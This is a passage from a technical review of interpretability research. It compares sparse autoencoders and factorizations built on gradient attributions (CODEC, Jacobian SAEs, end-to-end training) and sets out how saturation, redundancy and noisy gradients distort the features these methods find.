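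The approach also worked for a group of classes. Melander and colleagues added together all the latents with a correlation above 0.2 with dogs of any breed. Removing the leading channels in the last few blocks stopped the network from recognizing dogs but left its recognition of most other classes intact.

The CoinRun edit treated a pattern found in attributions as a direction in the activations. CODEC avoids this problem by removing whole channels. But a channel may serve several purposes, and removing it ends all of them. The small effect on other classes suggests that this did little damage here, at least when few channels were removed.

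Keeping only the selected channels is a less informative test. The altered network was accurate on the target class and poor on all others, which Melander and colleagues take as a sign that these channels are sufficient for recognizing the class. But a network that labeled every photograph "black widow" would produce the same result. Removing the other channels could well create such a bias, because the remaining ones were chosen for raising the black widow score. Counting how often the network labels other images as black widows would show whether it did.

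The objection about the target mostly does not apply to the removal test, because the test measures what happens when the altered network runs. An attribution that merely reflected the predicted class would not identify the channels that matter. The result does depend on the positive attributions. An activation latent for a class can include channels that are very active but lower the class score, and removing those would help the network recognize the class. Some of CODEC's advantage may therefore come simply from knowing whether each channel raises or lowers the score.

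Two simpler methods might have the same advantage. One would rank channels by their average attribution for the class, with no autoencoder. For pandas, the best attribution latent had a correlation of 0.6 with this average. The other would factorize the activations, as CRAFT does, and then use attributions to choose among the components. Melander and colleagues instead chose activation latents by their correlation with the class, which doesn't measure their influence on the output. Their experiment supports using attributions to select channels, but it doesn't show how much the dictionary contributes or whether attributions are needed before the factorization.

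### Recovering positions

Summing attributions over positions prevents the autoencoder from learning where a pattern occurs. A channel that detects curved edges might contribute to the "violin" output both at the edge of an instrument and at a musician's hand, but the table would contain only the total.

To recover some of this information, CODEC traces each latent's effect back to the pixels. For a selected channel c and position p, it multiplies the class score's gradient with respect to the activation by that activation's gradient with respect to pixel i. It adds up these products over the latent's channels and all positions, then multiplies the result by the pixel's value xᵢ:

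Cᵢ = xᵢ × Σ (∂F/∂a_c,p × ∂a_c,p/∂xᵢ)

This produces a separate heatmap for each latent. In the seventh block, two latents related to violins highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, and highlighted similar features in photographs of other classes. This suggests that a latent can represent a visual part that several classes share, even though the researchers selected it for its correlation with one class.

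The heatmaps are only illustrations, because Melander and colleagues chose the examples and didn't check whether altering the wood or the hands changes the contribution. To save computation, they also used the gradient at the original image instead of averaging it over ten steps. The pixel values in each map therefore add up to a simpler estimate of the latent's contribution, which can differ from the integrated gradients that CODEC used to find the latent.

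### Vision transformers

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. They studied three places in each block: the residual stream at the end of the block, the hidden units of the MLP, and the outputs of the attention heads before the model mixes them. They computed attributions for the probability of the top class rather than its score, and separated positive and negative attributions before summing them across image patches.

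Attributions were again sparser than activations. In the attention layers, the Hoyer index was 0.1 to 0.2 higher, about the same increase that random weights produced in the calculation above. The influence was not concentrated in particular heads. When Melander and colleagues summed the attributions within each of the 12 heads, the totals were only slightly sparser than totals for random groups of the same units.

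Activation latents correlated more strongly with classes than attribution latents did, the reverse of the result for ResNet-50. Attribution latents were still better for removing a class, and in the residual stream their advantage grew towards the last blocks. Removing the leading units of activation latents in the deeper half of the model harmed the randomly chosen class more than the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active units for a class may suppress it, much as inhibitory neurons can carry information about a feature in order to reduce the response to it.

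The attribution latents gave better ablation results even though they correlated less with the class, so their advantage can't come from choosing latents that track the class more closely. This is some of the paper's best evidence for weighting by influence.

The activation autoencoder may have been at a disadvantage, though. Melander and colleagues used the same default settings as for ResNet-50, including a non-negative dictionary. ResNet-50's activations are never negative, but residual stream activations often are, and a non-negative dictionary with non-negative strengths can't reproduce negative values. A signed dictionary, or separate columns for positive and negative activations, would have made the comparison fairer.

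The effects were also weaker than in ResNet-50. They were smallest in the attention layers, where attribution latents achieved about half of the largest possible effect in the last few blocks. In the MLPs, the advantage disappeared at the end of the network. Weak effects were expected in both, because the residual stream bypasses them. The experiments were small, with six trials per layer, each using ten classes and ten photographs per class.

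### Retina models

The retina experiments avoid the problem of a target that changes with the predicted class. Melander and colleagues used networks with 8 channels in each of two hidden layers, which predict how 4 to 17 recorded retinal cells respond to natural scenes. As the target, they took the surprisal of the cells' joint response x,

I(x) = −log₂ P(x)

which is high when the response is unusual. They estimated it from (x − μ)′Σ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the mean response and Σ is the covariance matrix of the cells. This expression measures how far the response is from its mean, relative to how the cells normally vary together.

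A positive attribution means that a unit made the response more surprising, but the unit could have done this either by driving a cell to fire unusually strongly or by silencing a cell that would normally be active. To see what a latent did, Melander and colleagues therefore compared its strength over time with each cell's firing.

Different latents drove the cells at different times. Grouping the cells by which latents were active when they fired gave three clusters, which were similar for both hidden layers. A single latent often made several cells sensitive to similar visual patterns. When several latents were active at once, the pattern a cell was sensitive to depended on the combination, and ranged from a bright centre with a dark surround to stripes or more complex textures.

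The hidden units in these models resemble neurons recorded in real retinas, so the latents suggest which neurons to manipulate in an experiment, which would be a stronger test than the model can provide. The retina results show that CODEC can describe a computation that has no classes, but Melander and colleagues did not compare these latents with ones trained on activations.

Adding up a unit's effects can also hide how it works. Liu and colleagues split each attribution into paths, each running from the input to the output through one unit or channel in every layer. In a retina model with 16 channels in each of two layers, 256 paths lead to every cell. Many channels had strong positive and negative paths that partly cancelled, and the strongest negative paths often went through the same second-layer channels as the strongest positive ones. In a PCA of one cell's path attributions, four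 components explained 88 percent of the variance, and each combined positive and negative paths.

In their digit network, the unit they examined was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because its many positive and negative paths nearly cancelled. CODEC would give this unit an attribution close to zero, which reasonably describes its net effect but does not mean that later layers ignore it.

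### Language models

For language models, Melander and colleagues only measured how long the attributions take to compute. They used the entropy of Gemma-3n's output as the target and projected that integrated gradients would take about 11 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens, only slightly longer than for 128 tokens. They did not train an autoencoder on these attributions, so it is unknown whether CODEC finds useful latents in a language model.

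Other work suggests that attributions in language models can be sparse enough for such a method. Arora and colleagues used gradients to trace how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of hidden units for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those units. However, they studied individual units on chosen tasks and did not look for recurring patterns across ordinary text.

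Language models show a split between correlation and control similar to the one in the vision transformer. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding one direction for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender. The activation version fills in "she" or "he" in a sentence and averages the difference between the resulting activations. The gradient version stops before the pronoun, computes the gradient of the loss for each of the two words, and averages the difference between the gradients. Over 15 tasks and ten models, activations were best for detecting a concept, while gradients were better for changing the model's behaviour.

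The two versions also differ in timing. The activation version uses activations from after the model has read the pronoun, which makes detection easier, but an intervention has to act before the model predicts the pronoun. Drechsel and Herbold partly checked the effect of timing with ordinary sparse autoencoders. When they selected latents just before the pronoun instead of after it, detection got worse and intervention improved in most models, but it was still far less effective than with gradients, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Their method doesn't multiply gradients by activations or learn a dictionary, so it supports using gradients to find directions for steering but leaves CODEC itself untested on language.

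## Sparse autoencoders trained with gradient information

The entries in CODEC's dictionary are patterns of attribution rather than directions in the activations. Other methods still train an autoencoder to reconstruct activations, but use gradients to favour latents that influence the output.

### Penalizing scattered attributions

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed a method called attribution dictionary learning. They described features as having a dual nature: "representations" when viewed from the input, and "actions" when viewed from the output. An ordinary autoencoder describes each input with few latents, but its effect on the output may still be spread over many of them. The proposal aims for sparsity in both senses, by minimizing

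‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ + α Σ |fᵢ(dᵢ · g)| + β |(x − x̂) · g|

Here dᵢ is the dictionary entry of latent i, fᵢ is its strength, and g is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the activations x. The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The third sums the latents' absolute attributions, which favours explaining the loss with few latents. The fourth penalizes attribution that the reconstruction leaves out. Computing the new terms requires only one stored gradient vector per token, because the gradient with respect to a latent's strength is dᵢ · g.

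The fourth term can make the autoencoder represent a small but influential feature that it would otherwise miss. In the two-unit example, where the output is 4 times unit 2, an ordinary autoencoder with λ = 2 had no active latents on input D, (0, 1). If the output is the target, the gradient is (0, 4). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the best strength for a latent along unit 2 rises from 0 to 0.8. An error in unit 1 adds nothing to the fourth term because that unit does not affect the output. But if α and β are equal, the two new terms cancel out in this example and the latent stays off, so the result depends on the balance between α and β.

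The third term discourages latents whose effects cancel. On input B of the same example, latents aligned with the two units have a total absolute attribution of 4, but rotating the latents by 45 degrees raises the total to 40.

However, this term does not solve the red square problem. Suppose a "red" latent and a "square" latent have attributions of 3 and 2. A single "red square" latent that replaces them has an attribution of 5, which is the same total. If the two effects had opposite signs, the combined latent would have a smaller total. Merging latents that are active together therefore never increases the attribution penalty, and the ordinary sparsity penalty still favours merging them, even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

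Anthropic briefly tried the method on a one-layer transformer. At first glance, the features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers considered this inconclusive. A one-layer model is also a weak test of the method because very little computation follows the activations.

In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant knew of no one who had tried attribution dictionary learning on larger models. Another had found attribution penalties hard to optimize and very sensitive to settings. The researcher warned against generalizing from this experience, because the project split a network's weights into parts rather than training autoencoders and had other complications. But Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, also found that including gradients in an autoencoder's loss tended to be unstable and computationally demanding.

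### Penalizing connections between latents

A narrower gradient penalty has worked better. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders together, one on the input x of an MLP block and one on its output y. They wanted each output latent to depend on only a few input latents so that the computation would be easier to understand, just as a computer function with 5 arguments is easier to understand than one with 32,000.

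Both are TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest strengths on each input and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents, so the loss needs no separate penalty for it. Farnik and colleagues minimized

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. With 32,000 latents on each side, the full table J would have about a billion entries for every token. But at most k latents are active on each side, so only k² entries matter, or 1,024 when k is 32. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for these entries that replaces k backward passes with three matrix multiplications. On the small language model Pythia-70m, training a pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary autoencoder, so the penalty itself added only a few minutes.

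In the larger Pythia-410m, the penalty made strong connections much rarer and reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. Larger values of λ reduced reconstruction quality more, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. Automated interpretability scores for the latents stayed about the same.

Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. Connections were sparser in the trained model, and the penalty had a larger effect there, which suggests that the penalty captures structure the model learned. This control is useful because ordinary autoencoders get roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random models, according to earlier work they cite.

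The penalty uses gradients, which might not predict the effect of larger changes. To check, the researchers subtracted 1 from the strengths of input latents, whose median strength was 2.5. For 97.7 percent of pairs of input and output latents, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the gradient predicted. Since most connections were close to zero, this figure mainly confirms that connections with near-zero gradients also have little effect under larger changes. The test also covered only one MLP block, whereas an attribution to the model's output depends on gradients through many layers.

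Unlike the local interaction basis, Jacobian autoencoders can find more features than a layer has dimensions. However, their penalty only makes influence sparse and does not favour influential latents. A latent that has no effect on the MLP's output adds nothing to the penalty, and the reconstruction terms may still reward the autoencoder for learning it. The method also handles only one MLP block at a time, so it does not measure whether a latent affects the model's final output.

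### Choosing active latents by their estimated effect

Olmo and colleagues used gradients to decide which latents are active, rather than including them in the loss. To test whether the size of a reconstruction error predicts its effect on the model's loss, they first added random perturbations to hidden activations and measured the change in loss. The size of a perturbation correlated only weakly with this change, and its effect could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. The change predicted by the gradient generally correlated more strongly with the measured change, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

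The sizes in each comparison varied by a factor of about 14 at most. Size would probably have been a better predictor over a wider range, but a finished autoencoder's errors may not vary that much either. Ordinary training treats two errors of equal size as equally bad, but these measurements suggest they often are not.

Olmo and colleagues also compared gradients along random directions with gradients along the difference between two real activation vectors. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, gradients were larger along the real differences, even when the random directions matched the covariance of the activations. They assumed that the difference between two activation vectors is a combination of features, and so took this as evidence that the output is especially sensitive to features.

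Their gradient autoencoder keeps the k latents with the highest values of

zᵢ(1 + β|dᵢ · g|)

where zᵢ is the strength the encoder assigns to latent i, and g is again the gradient of the model's loss. The selected latents keep their original strengths zᵢ, and the others become zero. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, which sounds extreme, but the average gradient along a latent in their autoencoder was only between 0.00002 and 0.00003. The gradient part therefore counts about two to three times as much as the activation part. For example, a latent with a strength of 5 and a gradient of 0.00001 gets a score of 10, while one with a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.00004 gets 15 and takes precedence. With a much larger β, the reconstruction became worse and the model's loss rose, so the activation part was necessary too.

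The autoencoder still trains to minimize reconstruction error, but it must use latents that affect the network's loss. Latents that the rule leaves out for an input receive no updates from that input, so the dictionary gradually shifts towards influential directions.

Most of the experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small. At the same sparsity, gradient autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as accurately as ordinary TopK autoencoders, and their reconstructions raised the model's loss slightly less. This advantage also held on larger versions of GPT-2. Gradient autoencoders also had fewer dead latents, meaning latents that stayed inactive for five consecutive batches. With 32 active latents per token, 34 percent were dead, compared with 43 percent for TopK. With 64, the figures were 19 and 26 percent.

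The largest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that each latent should promote. They then added the latent's direction to the activations and measured how much more likely these tokens became. On average, latents from the gradient autoencoder increased the probability of these tokens by over five times as much as latents from the TopK autoencoder did, and increased the probability of other tokens less.

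The strongest latents were about equally powerful in both autoencoders. The averages differed because fewer of the gradient autoencoder's latents had no effect on their tokens. The method therefore seems to produce a larger number of useful latents rather than unusually powerful ones. But the test only detects latents that promote particular tokens, not ones that redirect attention.

In a blind test, three people judged whether each of 384 latents represented a single concept, and they rated latents from gradient and TopK autoencoders about equally. The gradient autoencoder's latents tended to have closer neighbours in the dictionary, and the most tightly clustered ones tended to point in more influential directions. The gradient autoencoder may be describing those directions in finer detail or splitting single features into near-duplicates.

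### Needing the next token to find the active latents

An ordinary autoencoder needs only the activations to determine which latents are active. A gradient autoencoder also needs gradients, which require running the rest of the model forwards and backwards, even after training. Olmo and colleagues found that these extra passes did not noticeably increase the computation needed for training on GPT-2.

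A more basic problem is that the method needs a loss, which depends on the next token. A researcher who wants to monitor a model as it writes must wait for that token or choose another target. The same activations can also produce different active latents depending on what comes next. In the earlier example with "is" and "are", the gradient part of the score would be four times as large when the less likely word came next. The active latents therefore reflect both the model's state and the text that follows. Olmo and colleagues also note that the output may be insensitive to very small changes around real activations, in which case the gradient would miss the effects of larger changes.

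Choosing latents by influence rather than activation greatly changes which ones are selected. Shu and colleagues' similarly named GradSAE applies gradients to an already trained autoencoder. They found that only 18 percent of the latents with the highest activations also ranked among the top latents by gradient times activation.

### Keeping influential latents between training runs

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025) uses attribution only to decide what carries over from one training run to the next, so the autoencoder doesn't need gradients after training. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the later latents, which encourages the early latents to capture broad features.

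They trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, then scored the latents in its smallest dictionary by the absolute value of gradient times activation. They used each latent's 99th percentile over tokens instead of its average, so that a latent with strong but infrequent effects could still rank highly. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total score. In the next round, these latents kept their encoder directions, and everything else was randomly reinitialized. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two.

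New autoencoders built around these 197 latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several measures in SAEBench, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. However, the main version exempts the 197 from its limit on active latents, so it can use many more latents per token than the autoencoders it was compared with, which could explain part of the improvement. The selection is also stable partly by design, because each round gives the previously selected latents a fixed place and exempts them from the competition.

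### Training on the network's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction error from the loss altogether. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the remaining layers of the model, and minimized

KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ fᵢ

where y and ŷ are the next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and φ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Only the autoencoder changes during training, while the model's weights stay fixed.

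This loss is closely related to weighting by gradients. For a small error e = x − x̂, the divergence at a single position is approximately

½ Σₜ p(t)(gₜ · e)²

where p(t) is the model's probability for token t and gₜ is the gradient of log p(t) with respect to the activations. NPEFF uses the same formula for changes in a model's parameters. End-to-end training thus resembles ordinary reconstruction, except that errors count in proportion to their squared effect on the output. In the two-unit example, an error in unit 1 would count for nothing. The sum covers every possible next token, so the result does not depend on which one follows. After training, the encoder needs only the activations to find the active latents.

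Braun and colleagues compared three kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 46,080 latents. The table shows one of each kind from layer 6, chosen because they raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.14 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.14 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.12 |

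The ordinary autoencoder needed more than twice as many active latents as the end-to-end version. The pattern was the same in layers 2 and 10. When the researchers matched the number of active latents instead, each end-to-end version raised the loss by less than 45 percent as much as the ordinary one did. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary autoencoder twice the data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably improve it.

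### Reproducing the output in a different way

An autoencoder can match the network's output without reproducing its activations. Suppose a feature has the activation pattern (1, 3) and the gradient is (3, 1), as in an earlier example, so that the feature contributes 6 to the output. An autoencoder that reproduces the pattern needs a latent with a strength of 3.16. A latent along the gradient replaces the activations with (1.8, 0.6) and makes the same contribution with a strength of only 1.90. End-to-end training favours the second latent because it has a lower sparsity penalty, even though the network may never produce such activations. The latent would be an "action" in Anthropic's sense, but a poor "representation".

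Braun and colleagues found signs that something similar happens in GPT-2. End-to-end autoencoders closely matched the model's output, but they changed the activations in every later layer much more than ordinary autoencoders did. Different random starting values also led to quite different latents, so many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output in different ways.

The third autoencoder in the table reduces this problem by adding the reconstruction errors in all later layers to the loss. It preserved the activations in those layers about as well as the ordinary autoencoder did, and training from different starting points produced similar latents. It needed somewhat more active latents than the purely end-to-end version, but far fewer than the ordinary one. In one case, it did not faithfully reproduce a direction that the ordinary autoencoder did. That direction had little effect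 on the output, so this was the kind of omission the researchers wanted. Its latents scored as high as ordinary ones, or higher, on automated measures of interpretability.

End-to-end latents may also be less useful for intervention. Olmo and colleagues note that they seem to influence the output less than ordinary latents do, and cite Lee and Heimersheim's hypothesis that end-to-end training exploits activations outside the usual range. The example with two units, however, suggests their effects should be stronger. In a small sample from layer 7, gradients along end-to-end latents were slightly larger than along TopK latents, so any weakness must appear only with larger changes to the latents. A possible explanation is that end-to-end latents work mainly in combination with one another. The human raters also found them slightly less interpretable than latents from gradient or TopK autoencoders.

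### Fine-tuning an ordinary autoencoder instead

Later work has made full end-to-end training look largely unnecessary for preserving a model's predictions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained TopK autoencoders on reconstruction error alone for most of 500 million tokens. For the last 25 million, the loss was

½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

with α adjusted on every batch to make the two terms equal. Across the experiments, such fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 percent of the extra loss that the reconstructions caused.

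On Gemma 2 2B, it did as well as or better than end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, but worse with 20. It took about half the time to train. The end-to-end autoencoders in this comparison also included reconstruction error in their loss, unlike the purely end-to-end version that Braun and colleagues trained.

Very small corrections achieved much of the improvement. Changing the autoencoder's weights by a matrix of rank 2, which can alter only two directions, gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. Adding a small network after the autoencoder gave about 60 percent of that benefit, but it helped very little when Karvonen had already fine-tuned the autoencoder. Karvonen concluded that these methods all fix the same simple error. Ordinary autoencoders may therefore increase the model's loss mainly because of a correctable distortion rather than because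 they have learned the wrong features. If so, the large advantage of end-to-end training in 2024 is weaker evidence that it finds better features.

SAEBench gives further reason for caution. End-to-end autoencoders increased the model's loss about as little as the fine-tuned ones, but scored notably lower on several tests. One of these, RAVEL, measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language. Two other tests measure whether ablating a concept's latents removes that concept from a classifier trained on the activations.

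Fine-tuning improved RAVEL scores for autoencoders with an ordinary sparsity penalty but lowered them for TopK autoencoders. On the test of removing unwanted correlations from a classifier, it helped TopK autoencoders and hurt those with the ordinary penalty. Karvonen suggests that training through the whole model may work less well because it must process tokens in their original order, whereas ordinary training can shuffle them. Larger batches should reduce this problem. They made little difference to fine-tuning, but Karvonen did not test them with full end-to-end training. The benchmark may also give higher scores to features that people can name, and end-to-end latents could be closer to the model's own computation despite their lower scores.

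Karvonen also tried fine-tuning with the divergence alone, without the reconstruction error. The model's loss was almost the same as with both terms, but the autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

Google DeepMind adopted the shorter method for part of Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. According to McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, the team trained its autoencoders on reconstruction error and then fine-tuned "a select few" with

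(‖x − x̂‖² + αβ KL)/(1 + β)

where α again puts the two terms on the same scale and β sets the relative weight of the output. With β = 1, this is Karvonen's loss, and with β = 0, it is ordinary reconstruction. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team added that it had made fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) also trains a dictionary to preserve a model's output, in this case the estimated direction of neutrinos, to test whether the dictionary recovers physical mechanisms that people can name. Replacing the activations with an ordinary dictionary's reconstructions changed the estimated direction by only 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees for replacing them with their mean. When ordinary reconstruction preserves the output this well, end-to-end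 training has little error left to correct, though it could still lead to different latents.

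## How errors and choices in attribution distort the features

Attributions can distort the features that a factorization finds in two ways. An attribution may be wrong about a unit's influence, for example because the gradient is zero at a point where the unit matters. Or it may be accurate but cover only one target and one set of inputs, which leaves out the unit's other effects. Both problems arise before the factorization starts, unlike PRCA's mixing of irrelevant units into its first component.

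### Saturation

Suppose the output is min(1, h), which rises with the activation h until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At h = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is 0, even though setting h to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give 2 × 0.5 = 1, because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function to argue for an axiom they call sensitivity. This axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one variable and give different outputs, that variable receives a non-zero attribution.

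To see the effect on a factorization, add a second unit with a small influence, so that the output is min(1, h₁) + 0.2h₂. Each attribution column lists unit 1 and then unit 2:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0, 0.2 | 1, 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 |

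With gradient times activation, unit 1's column is all zeros, so PCA and NMF both return only unit 2. With integrated gradients, unit 1 accounts for 96 percent of the variance.

Partial saturation is harder to notice. If unit 1 had an activation of 0.5 on some inputs, its attribution would be 0.5 on those inputs and 0 on inputs where its activation is 2. The resulting component would be strongest where the feature is weak, so a researcher who labelled it from its top examples would never see the clearest examples of the feature.

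*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced another remedy, DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with ratios of differences from a reference input. Here the ratio is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, so the attribution is again 1. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

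### Redundancy

Ablating one unit at a time can also miss influence. Suppose the output is min(1, h₁ + h₂) and both activations are 1. The output is flat once the sum exceeds 1, so both gradients are zero. Ablating either unit lowers the sum from 2 to 1, which leaves the output at 1, so both ablation scores are zero too. Yet ablating both units lowers the output to 0. If the two units are always active together, both methods give them columns of zeros, and factorizing either table can't find them.

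Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each unit 0.5, and NMF then finds the component (0.5, 0.5). The component shows that the pair matters but not how the two units combine. If the output were h₁ × h₂ instead, each unit would also get 0.5 at (1, 1) and NMF would find the same component, even though ablating either unit would now remove the whole output.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of redundancy in the attention of language models. The attention weights come from a softmax over one score per position, so they add up to 1. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while a third has almost no weight and a value of 0. Removing one of the two large scores shifts its weight to the other, so the weighted sum of the values stays at 1 unless both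 are removed.

The gradient of the target z with respect to score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where sⱼ is the weight of position j and gⱼ is the rate at which the target changes with that weight. If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, all the large terms are zero. Edin and colleagues searched the most important 1 percent of attention weights and found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on the thresholds they chose, but they found cases in every input.

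The correction by Edin and colleagues flattens the softmax during the backward pass. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, doubling the softmax's temperature raises the third position's weight from 0.3 to 4 percent, which is enough for its different value to keep the gradient from vanishing. The correction requires no extra passes, but it assumes that any change to the network would alter all the redundant scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and that whether to estimate joint or individual effects depends on the causal question.

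Their full method, GIM, adds two older corrections, one for normalization layers and one for multiplications, where gradients count the same input twice. On a benchmark for locating the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, GIM scored 2.13 on average, against 1.56 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. The softmax correction may explain little of this gain. In a separate test of input tokens on Gemma 2 2B, removing it lowered one faithfulness score from 0.59 to 0.53. The score fell to 0.37 without the normalization correction and to 0.09 without the multiplication correction.

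### Flat regions and noisy gradients

Olmo and colleagues raised the possibility that a model's output is insensitive to small changes around real activations. Suppose a unit with activation h controls the output through a steep but smooth switch, 1/(1 + e^(−100(h − 1))), which jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 near h = 1. At h = 2 the gradient is practically zero, so a second unit that adds only 0.001 times its activation to the output would get a larger attribution than the first.

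Integrated gradients correct this only if some points on the path land on the switch. With ten evenly spaced points, one of them exactly at h = 1, the estimate is 5 instead of 1. Moving every point back by half a step reduces the estimate to 0.002. With 100 points, the estimate is 1.00. Comparing the total attribution with the actual change in output would expose both errors, but a researcher who skipped this check could find a component five times too large or miss it entirely.

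Gradients can also vary too much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this gradient shattering and describes it as a more serious failure than saturation. Suppose one unit contributes h₁ + 0.1 sin(100h₁) to the output, which never differs from h₁ by more than 0.1, and an independent unit contributes 3h₂. The gradient for unit 1 swings between −9 and 11. If both activations are spread evenly between 0 and 2, gradient times activation has a variance of about 66 for unit 1 and 3 for unit 2. PCA therefore assigns about 96 percent of the variance to unit 1, even though it influences the output less. With integrated gradients, the variances are about 0.34 and 3, which ranks the units correctly.

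### Slopes that activations do not determine

Avoiding these errors by using only recorded activations and outputs, without gradients, can leave a unit's influence completely undetermined. Suppose the only activation vectors in the data are (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5), with outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The output could equal h₁ or h₁ + 100(h₂ − 5), since both formulas fit the data perfectly. Setting unit 2 to zero would change nothing under the first formula but would lower the output by 500 under the second.

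The proof by Guo and colleagues mentioned earlier shows that this case arises whenever an intervention's average change is not a linear combination of differences between observed activation vectors. The intervention's first-order effect could then be any number, positive or negative, and no correlation, regression coefficient or other score computed from the records can narrow it down. The proof assumes that the network could be any function in a broad class of smooth functions, so further knowledge about the network might rule out some values.

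One backward pass per prompt gives the missing slope, which is 0 or 100 in the example. This requires white-box access, meaning the researcher can backpropagate through the network as well as observe its activations and outputs. The backward pass gives the slope only at the observed activations, so saturation can still distort the result.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, almost all of a typical steering direction lay outside the observed directions. This result partly reflects the small samples, because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11, and a group of that size can vary in no more than ten dimensions.

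They also split the estimated effect of ablating a latent into two parts. One is the latent's average activation times the average gradient, and the other is the covariance between activation and gradient across prompts. The covariance, which LIB leaves out, was the larger part for a substantial share of the latents they examined.

### Attribution graphs between latents

Researchers also compute attributions from the latents in one layer to those in the next and draw them as an attribution graph. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that such graphs are unreliable for TopK autoencoders, because a small change in the encoder's scores can change which k latents are active. Suppose k is 1, latent A has a score of 5 and latent B has a score of 4.9. A change that lowers A's score by 0.2 makes A drop from 5 to 0 and B jump from 0 to 4.9. The graph predicts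 that A will fall to 4.8 and that B will stay at 0.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK autoencoders on small Pythia language models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in strengths. Even reducing a latent's strength by a tenth changed which latents were active in the next layer in 19 to 25 percent of cases.

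On one pair of layers, the graph's median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change. Li's correction, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to every latent's score and selects the top k again, which reduced the error to 0.121. Integrated gradients with the same reselection had almost no error on autoencoders that Li trained. The TopK rule causes most of the problem. For one model and pair of layers, the uncorrected graph's error was 0.794 with TopK autoencoders but 0.075 with ReLU autoencoders, whose latents change strength continuously.

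The margin graph predicted the latents more accurately than the original graph but predicted the model's output less accurately. Li inserted each graph's predicted strengths into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error in this preference was 0.146 for the original graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents switch on or off, the reconstruction changes more than the activations do, and a shift in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct normally cancels the excess. Li's test held that part fixed, so the excess remained. The test covered only one task and one pair of autoencoders, but it shows that an attribution can be misleading about the network even when it is accurate about a dictionary's latents.

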